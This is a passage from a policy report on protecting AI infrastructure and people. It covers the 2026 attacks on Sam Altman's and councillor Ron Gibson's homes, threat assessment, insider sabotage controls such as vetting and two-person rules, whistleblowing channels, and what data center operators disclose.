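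Engineers could still learn from a disabled machine by taking it apart, but how much is disputed. In *Lithography War*, @lithos_graphein (2026), a pseudonymous engineer with 30 years in the field, argues that if ASML had to stop servicing the roughly 350 older machines it has in China, a Chinese company could study their parts and operating data and learn to build its own. Gilli and colleagues think that a smuggled EUV machine would speed up work on individual components but would not supply the experience, suppliers and maintenance skills needed to make and run such machines competitively. An invasion might give China more than a smuggled machine would, because some of TSMC's engineers would probably still be in Taiwan.

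The ability to stop the machines remotely also creates a risk in peacetime, because a mistake, a hacker or a dishonest employee could stop many fabs at once. That would be far worse than any accident in the table. If the shutdown exists, ASML should require several people in different places to approve it, limit each command to one site and test that the machines can restart. Governments and TSMC also need to agree in advance on what would justify using it, because during a blockade they could argue for weeks about whether an invasion had begun.

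## Protecting staff and local officials

In April 2026 attackers struck the homes of OpenAI's Sam Altman and the Indianapolis councillor Ron Gibson. Altman had guards at home, but very few councillors do.

### The attack on Sam Altman's home

On 13 April federal prosecutors charged Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas. In a sworn statement, *Criminal Complaint* (Villalobos, 2026), the FBI alleges that at about 3:37 a.m. on 10 April he threw a lit Molotov cocktail at two neighboring houses that Altman owns, setting fire to the top of a driveway gate. At about 5:00 a.m. he allegedly struck the glass doors of OpenAI's headquarters with a chair and told guards he had come to burn the building down and kill anyone inside. Police arrested him there. Nobody was hurt at either place.

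Associated Press' *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026) puts the two events less than an hour apart, but the times in the complaint differ by almost an hour and a half. A company could warn its other sites in that time if someone on night duty had the authority to do it.

Police found a document on Moreno-Gama, and he appears to have emailed a similar version to people at his former college that day. According to Villalobos, the document's first part stated that Moreno-Gama had killed or tried to kill Altman, and listed names and addresses of apparent AI executives, board members and investors. The second part was about human extinction, and the third was a letter to Altman in case he survived.

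The federal charges are attempted destruction of property by means of explosives, which carries five to 20 years in prison, and possession of an unregistered firearm, which under federal law includes Molotov cocktails and carries up to ten years. California prosecutors added charges of attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard at his home. The state charges carry 19 years to life. The Associated Press quoted the US attorney, Craig Missakian, as promising to treat the case as domestic terrorism. In his full statement, published in HSToday's *Texas Man Charged in Molotov Cocktail Attack on CEO Sam Altman's Home* (2026), he promised to do so if the evidence shows that the attacker wanted to change public policy or coerce officials.

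Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges on 5 May. Bloomberg Government's *Sam Altman Attacker Had Mental Health Crisis, Defense Says* (2026) quotes his public defender, Diamond Ward, calling the case "a property crime at best". She later said he had been suffering from acute psychosis and was receiving treatment. The FBI's acting head in San Francisco called the attack planned and targeted. Both accounts could be true, since people with psychosis can make plans, and a court will have to decide what he intended.

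The court heard on 8 July that he has a diagnosis that could qualify him for diversion, which replaces prosecution with treatment. The defense was not seeking diversion at that time, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The judge scheduled a preliminary hearing for 19 August to decide whether there is enough evidence for a trial. No verdict was publicly known in the state or federal case in early December 2026, and the law presumes him innocent.

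### The gunfire two days later

Police went to Altman's neighborhood just before 3 a.m. on 12 April after a report of possible shots. They learned that a car with two people inside had driven past a residence around that time. The San Francisco Police Department's *SFPD Arrests Suspects involved in Shooting #26-044* (2026) reports that officers arrested a man and a woman, seized three firearms and booked the pair for negligent discharge of a gun, an offense that doesn't require intent to hit anyone.

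News outlets disagreed about the target. ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman's home struck by gunfire* (2026) attributed the claim in its headline to the police, but the police statement mentions neither Altman nor damage to any house. An OpenAI spokesperson told Fox News (2026) that the incident had no connection to Altman and that nothing indicated his home was the target. No charge linking the pair to Altman was publicly known in early December. Researchers should leave this incident out of counts of attacks on the AI industry unless new evidence appears.

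### The shots at Ron Gibson's home

Gibson's case came first. Between 12:45 and 12:50 a.m. on 6 April, someone fired 13 rounds at his front door and left a note that read "No Data Centers," according to the councillor's statement in WFYI (2026). The gunfire woke Gibson and his eight-year-old son, who were unhurt. Gibson told Mirror Indy that the bullets struck a few steps from the table where his son had played with Legos the day before. Less than a week before the shooting, Gibson had spoken in favor of a proposed data center in his district.

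Police believed the shooting was an "isolated, targeted incident," and the FBI joined the investigation. The note suggests a motive but doesn't identify anyone. The shooter could be a neighbor, an outsider or someone with a different quarrel using the dispute as cover. No arrest was publicly known as of early December 2026.

Gibson also faced lawful political opposition, which officials are not entitled to be protected from. In April organizers with the Black Church Coalition warned that he and other councillors who supported data centers against their constituents' wishes could expect a fight at election time. By December such campaigns were under way, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *Data centers fuel campaigns against incumbent Indy councilors* (2026). No evidence connects these organizers with the shooting.

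### Who is most exposed

The table ranks five groups by the gap between how easy they are to find and how much protection they usually have. The order is a judgment and doesn't reflect the chance of an attack, which is probably highest for executives.

| Rank | Group | Visibility | Usual protection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Officials who vote on projects | Public names, votes, meetings and often home addresses | Police at some meetings, little at home |
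| 2 | Researchers | Names on papers, conference programs and social media | Guarded offices, little at home |
| 3 | Technicians and guards | Few people know their names, but they work at a known site | Barriers and alarms, though guards have to meet an attacker |
| 4 | Construction workers | Large crews on open or half-finished sites | Site fences and guards, which vary by contractor |
| 5 | Executives | Famous names and faces | Bodyguards, secure cars and home guards at the largest companies |

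Guards can be in danger even when someone else is the target. Guards confronted the suspect at OpenAI's headquarters, and prosecutors allege that he tried to kill another guard at Altman's home. An employer that buys more protection for an executive should therefore check the guards' training, equipment and medical cover. It should also expect some target substitution, since an attacker may choose someone else if the executive is well guarded.

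### What companies spend

American stock market rules require listed companies to report what they spend on personal security for their top executives, because regulators treat protection at home and on private trips as a benefit. Annual filings from four of the companies that build or supply AI give these figures:

| Company | Executive | Reported cost |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | Mark Zuckerberg | About $27 million in 2024, including private flights and a $14 million security allowance |
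| Alphabet | Sundar Pichai | About $8.3 million in 2024 |
| Nvidia | Jensen Huang | About $3.5 million in the year to January 2025 |
| Amazon | Andy Jassy | About $1.1 million in 2024 |

The figures all predate the April attacks. They are hard to compare because companies treat flights and drivers differently. The figures also generally leave out security that counts as a business expense, such as office guards.

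The disclosure rules usually cover only about five executives at each company, so the filings don't show what protection researchers or technicians get. Those employees depend mostly on ordinary workplace rules. Since July 2024, most California employers have had to keep a written plan for preventing workplace violence, train their staff and log violent incidents. Employers can also ask a court to order someone who has threatened an employee to stay away. But the duty to have a plan doesn't cover employees working from a home of their own choosing. Construction workers usually depend on their contractor for protection, and the contractor may know less about threats than the company whose name is on the project.

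Nobody could give every councillor the kind of protection a chief executive has. At $40 an hour, posting one guard around the clock at the home of each of Indianapolis's 25 councillors would cost about $8.8 million a year, slightly more than Alphabet spent on Pichai's security alone. Fitting each home with a camera, better locks and a stronger door for $5,000 would cost $125,000 in total, paid once. The camera could help police identify a shooter, though none of these measures would stop a bullet.

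### How threat assessment works

Most people at risk will never have a bodyguard, so much of their protection has to come from noticing a dangerous person early. One method is behavioral threat assessment, in which a small team, usually including security staff, police and a mental health specialist, tries to judge whether a particular person is moving toward violence and how to stop it.

Threat assessment distinguishes between making a threat and posing one. In a study for the US Secret Service, Robert Fein and Bryan Vossekuil examined 83 people who had attacked, or come close to attacking, prominent Americans between 1949 and 1996. They reported in 1999 that fewer than one in ten had sent a threat to the target or to the police. A team that waits for threats will miss most attackers, so it also has to look at behavior.

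1. **Collect reports.** Staff, guards, relatives and forum moderators need one place to report a worry, and somebody has to read the reports every day. Three mildly strange messages to three offices may look serious once they are together.
2. **Separate venting from planning.** The team asks whether the person wants to express anger or has begun to choose a target, a time and a means. In a Virginia study of 188 threats by school students, staff judged about 70 percent to be transient, such as a remark made in anger and soon withdrawn.
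3. **Judge access and approach.** An angry person on another continent is less urgent than one who has appeared at the gate. Buying a ticket, visiting a home or asking about someone's schedule counts for more than another insult.
4. **Intervene early.** The team starts with the mildest step that could work, perhaps a conversation, a call to a relative or an offer of treatment. A ban from the site or a court order comes next, and an arrest if the person has committed a crime.
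5. **Review.** The team sets a date to look again, because losing a job or a court case can change the risk quickly. It closes the file when the concern has passed.

The allegations in the Altman case show why the second step is difficult. PauseAI, whose online forum Moreno-Gama had joined, counted about 34 messages from him in roughly two years. It found no explicit call for violence and had flagged one message as "ambiguous." Many harmless people write gloomy essays about AI, as he did in the weeks before the attack. He published several, including "A Eulogy for Man," according to SFist's *Two Arrested in Shooting Near Sam Altman's Home Following Separate Firebomb Attack* (2026).

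His earlier talk of "Luigi'ing" technology executives was a stronger sign, though still only talk. His alleged trip from Texas with a list of addresses involved planning, but few people may have known about it. An assessment team could have learned more from a relative or friend who knew of the trip than from hundreds of posts, if that person knew whom to call.

### The evidence and the error problem

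The best evidence for threat assessment comes from schools. In a randomized trial in 40 Virginia schools, published in 2012, Dewey Cornell and colleagues found that in schools using threat assessment, students who made threats were more likely to receive counseling and less likely to get a long suspension. This shows that threat assessment can make the response to threats fairer and more helpful, but the trial was far too small to show whether it prevents attacks, which are very rare.

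Evidence on threats to public figures is weaker. Britain's Fixated Threat Assessment Centre, a joint police and health service unit, deals with people obsessed with politicians or the royal family. A 2016 study of 100 of its cases found that worrying behavior and contacts with police fell after the unit stepped in. The study had no comparison group, and the unit tends to notice people when they are at their worst, so some would have improved anyway.

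Automated screening produces mostly false alarms, even if it covers only people who post hostile messages instead of every critic of data centers. Suppose a million people post hostile messages about AI and 1 in 10,000 of them would act, which is probably too high. If a screen catches 90 percent of those 100 people and wrongly flags 1 percent of everyone else, about 99 percent of its flags are wrong. Checking each of the roughly 10,000 flags for two hours would take ten people a full year.

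The same screen is much more accurate when a larger share of the group is dangerous. Suppose relatives, colleagues and guards have reported 10,000 people for specific behavior, and 1 in 100 of those would act. The screen again finds 90 of the 100, but now wrongly flags only 99 others, so almost half the flags are correct. Encouraging good reports therefore helps more than collecting more posts. About half the people flagged are still harmless, so the team's first response should do little damage if the flag is wrong.

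### Homes, travel and conferences

Both April attacks on homes happened at night, when the people inside were likely to be asleep. Home addresses are often easy to find. In the United States, property and voter records can be public, and companies called data brokers combine them with other information and sell the result. The Indiana Lawyer matched the location police gave to Gibson's address in public records (*Indy police, FBI investigating shots fired at City-County Council member's home*).

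An employer can pay a service to ask data brokers to remove staff members' details, but it has to keep paying because brokers collect the details again. Staff buying a home can ask a lawyer about holding it through a trust, which makes their names harder to find in property records. Neither step removes old copies or helps if neighbors or journalists publish the address. New Jersey's Daniel's Law, passed after a gunman killed a federal judge's son at the family home in 2020, lets judges, prosecutors and police officers demand that companies stop publishing their home addresses. The law doesn't cover AI researchers or councillors in general.

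If police find a list of names and addresses, everybody on it needs to know quickly, including junior researchers and investors with no security team. After the attack, Altman published a photo of his husband and their child in the hope that it "might dissuade the next person," but there is no way to tell whether it did.

Most travel precautions cost little money. Staff can wait until a trip ends to post about it, keep hotel details out of shared calendars, and give one colleague their schedule. Only a few people need a driver or guard, and usually only while there is a specific threat.

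Conferences are harder to protect because they exist to let strangers meet. Organizers can check registrations against identity documents, keep speakers' travel details private and agree on a police contact in advance. Searching the bags of 5,000 people at 20 seconds each takes about 28 hours of work, so getting everyone inside within an hour would need 28 lanes. A small workshop can search every bag, but a large conference may do better to search bags only at its most prominent talks.

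### Support after a threat

A person who receives a threat should keep the message, report it and stop reading new ones. A colleague can read them instead and pass on only what the person needs to know. The employer should name one contact so that the victim doesn't have to tell the story separately to the legal department, the security office and the police.

For the first few days the employer can offer a hotel room, a guard or a check of the locks, along with paid leave and counseling. Families need the same help, since the attacker may not know or care who is at home. The contact should also explain what the police are doing, even when there is no news. The team can then reduce protection in stages as it reviews the risk. If protection stops all at once, the victim may reasonably conclude that the company has lost interest.

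Employers should make the same offer to guards, cleaners and contractors. Hourly workers who lose pay by staying away may come in despite a threat, and contractors who expect to lose their contract for complaining may never report the threat.

### What protection costs

Protecting staff costs money and has other drawbacks. Researchers who keep their names off papers lose credit that helps them find their next job. A lab that removes its staff list becomes harder for students, journalists and critics to reach. Security briefings may put off some recruits, especially those with children, though hiding the risk from them would be worse. Companies can limit these problems by keeping names and work public while securing homes and keeping schedules private.

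Local officials have less freedom than staff to keep their home addresses private. A councillor usually has to live in the district, and voters and opponents need some way to check. A state can let an election office verify the address and keep it off the public website. Meeting by video protects officials and helps residents who can't travel, but it also makes angry residents easier to ignore. Holding open meetings in person and screening visitors at the door preserves more public contact, as long as residents don't have to give a reason for coming.

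### Threats to local officials

Threats to American officials were common before the fight over data centers. The Bridging Divides Initiative at Princeton University recorded roughly 600 incidents of threats and harassment against local officials in 2024, about 14 percent more than in 2023. In a national survey published that year by the Brennan Center for Justice, a law and policy institute, about 18 percent of local officeholders reported threats or attacks within the previous year and a half, and about 40 percent were less willing to run again or seek higher office. Both sources cover every kind of dispute, from school policy to policing.

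There is no known national count of officials who have resigned over threats about data centers. The clearest case of such a resignation is the treasurer of Saline Township, Michigan. Officials often give several reasons for leaving, or none, so a count would miss some who left out of fear. It would also miss those who stayed but changed their votes under threat.

Local officials mostly get help after an attack. Gibson got a police investigation with FBI support, which may catch the attacker but doesn't guard the house. Federal candidates have been able to spend campaign money on security since January 2025. Whether local candidates can do so depends on state law, and a township treasurer may have hardly any campaign money. After a gunman killed the Minnesota legislator Melissa Hortman and her husband at home in June 2025, some states removed legislators' addresses from official websites.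 Township boards and planning commissions seldom get the same attention.

A county could better protect its officials at modest cost by giving each one a named police contact, a home security check and a written plan before a disputed vote. Police could also watch the homes of those involved for a few nights after the vote.

A data center developer shouldn't pay directly for local officials' security. If an applicant paid for a councillor's door camera, the councillor would look bought, and opponents would have good reason to object. A state fund could cover the cost instead, financed by a small fee on every large building application, whether or not officials approve it. The fund could then protect councillors equally, however they vote on a data center.

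## Preventing sabotage by insiders

Fences, alarms and entry checks do little against insiders, because they are allowed in. An AI campus has a small permanent staff, but its insiders also include the people who build it, who may number in the thousands and come from many firms. A company that vets its own employees carefully may know little about a subcontractor's. Insiders can also attack a site before it opens. In December 1982, a man working on the construction of South Africa's Koeberg nuclear plant bombed it on behalf of the African National Congress. Nobody was hurt, but the plant opened about 18 months late.

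Fast construction makes sabotage harder to recognize. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), a report from the data center research group Uptime Institute, says that builders put up some large AI sites quickly, using designs like those of cryptocurrency mines. Shortages have also led owners to buy secondhand equipment or parts from unproven suppliers. If breakdowns are common, a deliberate one attracts less attention. Few people understand the whole system well enough to tell sabotage from an ordinary fault. The landlord's engineers know the power and cooling, the chip owner's technicians know the servers, and the AI company's researchers know the training software.

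### Error, grievance, coercion and malice

People with access can cause an outage for four main reasons, and each calls for a different response.

| Cause | What happens | What helps most |
|---|---|---|
| Error | Someone skips a step or follows a wrong instruction | Clear procedures and a second check |
| Grievance | Someone does damage over pay, discipline or status | Fair treatment, and a complaint route that works |
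| Coercion | An outsider threatens or blackmails an employee | A safe way to report the threat early |
| Malice | Someone sets out to do harm, for a cause or for money | Vetting, and limits on what one person can do |

Error is by far the most common way insiders cause harm. In Uptime's early 2026 survey, 92 percent of respondents said human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages of the past three years, and 31 percent called it a major contributor. Asked how the errors happened, 59 percent cited staff who failed to follow procedures, and 36 percent cited incorrect procedures. These figures reflect the respondents' own judgments and are weak evidence about the largest AI sites, most of which are new.

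Donnellan and colleagues list power, cooling and fire among the primary causes of outages, but not deliberate damage by staff, so their survey can't show how often outages are deliberate. Undetected sabotage would probably be counted as a technical fault or a mistake. Even so, mistakes are common enough that a measure that prevents both sabotage and mistakes will usually recover most of its cost by preventing mistakes.

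### Three recent cases

In October 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, confirmed that it had fired an intern who had "maliciously interfered" with the training of AI models, according to Fortune (2024). The company alleges that he tampered with code in June and July because he was unhappy with how it allocated resources. TechNode (2024) reports that ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan ($1.1 million) and a public apology. ByteDance said the damage was limited to one research project and did not affect its other business. No ruling was publicly known as of early December 2026.

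Yicai reported that a paper with the intern as first author won an award at NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, while the suit was pending. If ByteDance's allegation is true, someone with an excellent research record can still commit sabotage.

The costliest recent case was a fire outside the AI industry. On 7 April 2026 it destroyed a warehouse in Ontario, California, that held paper products for the manufacturer Kimberly-Clark. It injured nobody and caused about $500 million in damage. Prosecutors accuse Chamel Abdulkarim, a 29-year-old warehouse worker, of starting the fire and filming himself while complaining about pay, according to Good Morning America. *Ideology and Anger* (2026), published by ASIS International, an association of security professionals, reports that investigators also suspect hostility to corporations as a motive. Abdulkarim pleaded not guilty to the state charges on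 13 April (McMillan, *Suspect in Ontario warehouse fire pleads not guilty to arson charges*, 2026). No verdict was publicly known in early December.

Abdulkarim worked for NFI Industries, a distribution contractor, according to the City of Ontario. If the allegation is true, Kimberly-Clark lost its goods because of a dispute over wages that another company paid. The owner of an AI campus runs the same risk when contractors employ its guards and cleaners, so it has a security reason to ask how those contractors treat them.

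The OpenAI case of October 2026 involves alleged spying, not sabotage. OpenAI found a recording device in a conference room on 30 September and told the FBI, which arrested an engineer, Abdulrahman Alfozan, on 9 October. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that he had no authority to enter the room and that office cameras had recorded him near it about six times in September. OpenAI fired him and said it had no sign that he had improperly accessed or taken model weights, source code or customer data.

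Alfozan is charged with using or trying to use a device to intercept spoken communications, according to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026). Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026) reports that a judge refused him bail after prosecutors pointed to his frequent contact with a member of the Saudi royal family. His lawyer calls the allegations out of character, according to Forlini's *Lawyer of arrested OpenAI engineer says allegations are 'wholly out of character'* (2026). The Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026) says he pleaded not guilty on 6 November and faces up to five years in prison. The complaint does not explain what he might have wanted to do with any recordings.

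### The aggrieved worker and the disillusioned researcher

Veilleux-Lepage describes two kinds of insider who might turn to violence. One is the aggrieved worker, who has lost a job, income or professional pride to automation and already knows the building. Police tend to treat such cases as labor disputes or workplace violence, so counterterrorism units don't look for them. Veilleux-Lepage models this profile on the Ontario fire, but notes that the suspect did not mention AI.

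The disillusioned researcher has come to believe that they helped build something catastrophically dangerous and that nobody in authority will stop it. People who became similarly disillusioned with secret government work, such as the intelligence contractor Edward Snowden, leaked documents. Veilleux-Lepage gives two reasons why an AI researcher might choose sabotage instead. Leaking makes sense only if publicity can still lead governments or companies to act, and the researcher thinks there is no time left for that. The harm they fear also has not happened yet and would be irreversible, so exposing it afterwards would be useless.

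As of early December 2026, there was no publicly known case of an AI researcher committing or planning political violence. Of the two accused AI insiders, ByteDance's intern was a researcher, but his alleged grievance was about resources, and nobody has alleged that Alfozan acted out of concern about AI safety. Companies may deal with some cases privately, so the public record could be incomplete. In public, worried researchers have resigned, signed open letters and given interviews.

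The main objection to the researcher profile is that it casts suspicion on people who raise safety concerns. Many conscientious employees show both of its visible signs, a belief that AI could cause a catastrophe and a loss of faith in the company's leaders. Almost everyone investigated would be harmless, as with the screening of online critics, and a manager could use the profile to discredit a critic. Veilleux-Lepage himself warns against treating concern about AI as a sign of extremism.

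The profile is more useful for designing controls than for choosing whom to watch. It shows that senior researchers need the same limits on their access as contractors do. Limits based on a person's job apply whether that person is worried about AI, enthusiastic about it or a spy. An investigation should start with conduct, such as repeated attempts to enter a restricted room, and never with a person's opinions about AI.

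### Vetting and least access

Some of the best data on insider sabotage comes from a 2005 study by the US Secret Service and Carnegie Mellon University. It examined 49 cases in which insiders damaged an organization's computer systems or data. In 92 percent of them, an event such as a dismissal or a dispute set off the attack. Four in five of the attackers had already behaved in ways that worried people at work. The cases are old and include only insiders who were caught, but they help show which measures are likely to matter.

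Vetting checks a person's identity, work history and criminal record before they get access. American nuclear plants add a psychological assessment, train supervisors to notice changes in behavior, and repeat the background checks every few years, since people can change after passing the first one. A contractor's employee passed a Belgian security check in 2009, worked as an inspector at the Doel nuclear plant, and left in 2012 to fight in Syria. In the 49 cases, only 30 percent of the attackers had been arrested before, so a search of criminal records would have missed most of them.

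If a check costs $300, vetting 3,000 construction workers costs $900,000, which is little for a campus that costs billions. Waiting for the results may cost more, especially if the builder is in a hurry. A site can shorten the wait by giving everyone a quick identity check and saving the full investigation for people who will work on live power, cooling or control systems. It should judge each person by their own record. Distrusting staff from particular countries, as the OpenAI case may tempt employers to do, would be unfair to thousands of people, and American law generally forbids it.

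Least access means people can enter only the rooms and run only the commands their current job requires. For example, an electrician who works in one building has no key to the others, and a researcher can start a training run but can't delete another team's checkpoints.

Limits on what employees can do also reduce the damage from mistakes. In February 2017 an Amazon employee mistyped a command and took far more servers offline than intended, which disrupted many websites for about four hours. Amazon then changed the tool so that it removes servers more slowly and stops before too few are left. But strict limits may lock out the engineer on duty at night during an emergency. To avoid this, a site can provide temporary access that alerts a supervisor whenever someone uses it.

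### Two-person rules

Under a two-person rule, nobody may work on critical equipment alone, and both people must understand the task well enough to notice if something is wrong. At a data center, the rule could cover the main switchgear, the cooling controls and any command that can stop a whole building or erase backups. The second person can approve commands remotely.

In August 2014, someone deliberately disabled the main turbine of a reactor at the Doel nuclear plant, and the reactor stayed shut for more than four months. Nobody was hurt. Investigators concluded that it was sabotage but have never publicly established who did it. The plant then added cameras and stopped letting people into certain areas alone.

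Airlines found it harder to show that a similar rule was worth keeping, because pilots crash planes deliberately so rarely that nobody could measure whether the rule worked. In March 2015, a Germanwings co-pilot who was alone in the cockpit deliberately crashed an airliner in the French Alps, killing all 150 people on board. Within days, Europe's aviation regulator recommended that two people always be in the cockpit. A year later, it let airlines decide. Germanwings' parent company, Lufthansa, dropped the rule in 2017, arguing that it did not make flights safer and meant opening the cockpit door more often.

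The benefit of a two-person rule depends mostly on how closely the second person pays attention. Suppose one employee in 10,000 would damage equipment if left alone with it. The chance that two employees picked at random would both be such people is one in 100 million. But if the second person is distracted a tenth of the time, the rule stops only 90 percent of attempts. Attention usually lapses because the checks become habit. In August 2007 a US Air Force bomber carried six nuclear warheads from North Dakota to Louisiana by mistake because several people in succession had skipped their checks, and nobody noticed for about 36 hours.

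At Alder Ridge, the fictional campus described earlier, suppose technicians visit critical equipment 20 times a day for an hour each time, and a second technician costs $60 an hour. The rule would cost 20 × $60 × 365, or about $440,000 a year. Applying it to every task on the campus, including changing light bulbs, would roughly double the wage bill. Limiting it to a short list of critical tasks would cost less and make it easier for staff to take seriously. The second person can also read the procedure aloud from a checklist, which addresses the most common kind of error in Uptime's survey.

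### Logging, removing access and dismissal

A useful log links every door entry and every important command to a named person. It needs a copy that the people it covers can't change, and somebody has to read it. Logs deter some people. They also protect the innocent, because when investigators can't tell who was near a damaged machine, as at Doel, everyone with access remains under suspicion.

In the 2005 study, 59 percent of the attackers had left the organization before they attacked it. In September 2018, an engineer who had resigned from the technology company Cisco five months earlier deleted 456 virtual servers that supported its video meeting service. More than 16,000 accounts stopped working, some for two weeks. Cisco spent about $1.4 million on repairs and refunded more than $1 million to customers. A court sentenced the engineer to two years in prison.

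A site should cancel badges, keys and accounts on the day someone leaves, and change any shared passwords they knew. The site may not hear that a subcontractor has let somebody go, so it could make every contractor's badge expire after 30 days unless a named manager renews it. This costs almost nothing, though it will cause some annoyance at the gate when a manager forgets to renew a badge.

A grievance is most likely to turn into action when an employee is dismissed. To reduce this risk, a manager can explain the decision and how to appeal it in a private meeting, and the company can promptly pay what it owes. The company should withdraw access during that meeting, because an employee locked out the day before would learn of the dismissal that way. American law requires large employers to give 60 days' notice of many mass layoffs, but employees can stay on full pay during that period without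 access to critical equipment.

### Complaints and whistleblowing

Most of these controls limit what an insider can do, but a trusted way to complain can remove the motive for sabotage. It also gives colleagues a way to report warning signs. In the 2005 study, people around the attackers had often seen something wrong. Colleagues are more likely to report a friend's odd behavior if they expect the company to offer help before punishment. An employee facing blackmail needs to know that they won't lose their job for reporting it early.

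Aviation has long used this approach. Since 1976, American pilots, mechanics and air traffic controllers have sent NASA more than two million confidential reports of mistakes and hazards. The aviation regulator generally waives penalties for accidental violations that people report within ten days. Before the Germanwings crash, the co-pilot had hidden a serious mental illness from his employer, and French investigators thought he did so partly because he feared losing his license and income. European airlines must now give pilots access to a support program where they can talk to trained colleagues.

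Punishing employees who complain can also be expensive. In the 1990s the owner of the Millstone nuclear plant in Connecticut retaliated against employees who raised safety problems. By 1996 all three of its reactors were shut, and before any could restart, regulators made the company hire outsiders to oversee how it handled staff concerns. The first reactor restarted in 1998, and one of the three never reopened.

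The disillusioned researcher's reasoning depends on the belief that nobody will listen, and a researcher who can take a concern to the board or a regulator and get a reasoned answer has less cause to believe that. A California law that took effect in January 2026 protects some employees of leading AI developers who report catastrophic risks, and requires the largest developers to offer an anonymous internal channel for reports. But the law covers only employees whose work involves managing the most serious safety risks, so a guard or an electrician must rely on other laws or the company for protection.

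Agreements that stop former employees from speaking out hinder efforts to prevent insider sabotage. Until May 2024, departing OpenAI employees risked losing shares they had already earned if they refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI dropped the condition after it became public.

Monitoring staff can undermine these channels. If employees think the company searches their messages for signs of disloyalty, they will stop using its complaint line, and their colleagues will stop passing on worries. Monitoring may also encourage misconduct. Research led by the management scholar Chase Thiel found that American employees under surveillance were more likely to report damaging property, stealing equipment or working slowly on purpose. This could be because employers monitor people they already distrust, so the researchers also ran an experiment, in which people who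 knew they were being monitored cheated more on a task. Cheating on a task is very different from sabotage, but the result gives employers a reason to be cautious about monitoring.

A company can log who touches critical equipment without reading everyone's private messages. It should tell staff what it records, how long it keeps the records and who may see them. It should also forbid managers from using security logs to find out who made a complaint, and let someone outside the security department check that managers comply. Contractors' staff need access to the same complaint line as employees, with a promise that the company will not ask their employer to remove them for using it.

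None of this will stop an agent paid by a foreign government to get a job at the site, since that person has no complaint to make. A site depends on vetting, limited access and watchful colleagues to stop such an agent.

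## Deciding what to disclose

An outside attacker, unlike an insider, has to find out how a site works. Other people need much of the same information. Residents want to know how much water a campus will use, and fire crews have to know where the fuel is. Researchers use a site's capacity to estimate how fast AI is growing, and a foreign government may one day want to count the chips.

### Three groups of facts

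A company can usually decide whether to disclose a fact by asking whether anyone outside the company needs it to make a decision, whether a stranger could work it out anyway, and whether it would help someone get in or choose when to attack.

| Group | Facts | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Public | Location, owner, power capacity, yearly water and power use, noise, what residents should do in a fire | Voters and neighbors need them, and outsiders could discover most of them |
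| Shared with authorities | Full emergency plan, building layouts, position of fuel and chemicals, attempted break-ins, number of chips | Fire crews, police and regulators act on them, but neighbors can judge the project without them |
| Closed | Guard routines, camera positions, weaknesses that nobody has fixed yet | They would help an attacker directly, and almost nobody else needs them |

The level of detail in a disclosure can matter more than its subject. Residents can learn what they need to know from a yearly total of power use, while a reading every minute could let a competitor work out when a training run starts and stops. Facts that are harmless separately can also help an attacker when combined, so one person should read the permit application, the job advertisements and the contractors' websites together before they are published.

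The group of facts kept secret should stay small. Knowing about a fine or a noise complaint doesn't help an attacker, though companies may be tempted to call such embarrassing facts security secrets. British laboratories that signed the 2014 Concordat on Openness offer virtual tours, which they can do without revealing when guards change shifts.

### What secrecy about location still buys

A large campus can't stay hidden for long. According to its *Methodology*, Epoch AI learns of sites from news, company announcements and earlier research, then studies them using satellite images and permits. Cooling equipment, backup generators and a nearby substation together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. After reading that Amazon had data centers somewhere in Madison County, Mississippi, Epoch's staff searched images of the area, noticed freshly cleared land and matched the buildings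 to those at another Amazon site they already knew.

On 3 December 2026 Epoch AI estimated that its database covered 46 percent of the world's AI compute, with a likely range of 30 to 79 percent. The rest is not necessarily secret, because the database consists mostly of American sites and generally leaves out those that opened before 2024. The same methods can be used on foreign sites, and Epoch AI's *AI data centers* lists a November report on a Huawei data center in China. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that the research firm SemiAnalysis sells companies its own tracker.

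Keeping a big site's location secret gives almost no protection against a state, which can buy images of the site and also has spies. The list of 29 Iranian targets published in March is one sign of this. Secrecy protects better against people with little time or money. Someone acting alone may never notice an unmarked building in a business park, so a company loses little by keeping its name off a small site.

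Secrecy also protects facts that satellites can't photograph. Epoch AI often can't tell who uses a site, or how much of it they use, because companies keep their rental deals secret. Those details can help attackers choose a target. The attackers behind the Vilnius fire were almost certainly after one tenant's equipment.

Public databases could make an attacker's search easier, especially if they rank sites by size. But the largest campuses are in the news anyway, and Epoch AI built its database for researchers, policymakers and investors as well as the public. A database could publish its estimates without close-up pictures that label each piece of power equipment, though readers would then find the estimates harder to check.

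### Confidentiality agreements

Many American officials promise data center developers secrecy before residents have heard of a project. According to Michigan Public's *Tech companies and local officials are covering data center talks in NDAs* (2026), the sociologist Eric Bonds and a research partner found confidentiality agreements in at least 25 of the 31 Virginia projects they surveyed. In Louisiana, journalists' records requests turned up at least 54 agreements that elected officials had signed since early 2024, though some were for other kinds of projects.

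Developers and officials give mostly commercial reasons for confidentiality agreements. Wes Cummins, chief executive of the developer Applied Digital, told NPR that news of a planned campus can count as inside information about a listed company, and that an agreement keeps officials from accidentally breaking insider-trading rules. Louisiana's economic development secretary, Susan Bourgeois, argues that companies tell officials more when they are promised confidentiality. Critics reply that secrecy gives developers an advantage as they go from county to county looking for the best deal.

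None of this does much to protect a building from attack, because construction reveals whatever the agreement hid about the location. The loss of trust can last much longer than the secrecy. In Boyce, Louisiana, officials negotiated a $3.6 billion campus under code names, and a local board approved it in April 2026 with little discussion. At a town hall in June, residents jeered when they learned that an environmental study would stay private. Cummins himself said of the agreements, "it just feels sneaky to people."

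Nearby West Feliciana Parish signed no such agreement for a $10 billion data center. It posted the water, power and land deals on its website, along with its full contract with the company. Michigan Public reports that residents still worry about water, noise and tax breaks. But construction went ahead, which is evidence against the claim that large projects need secrecy.

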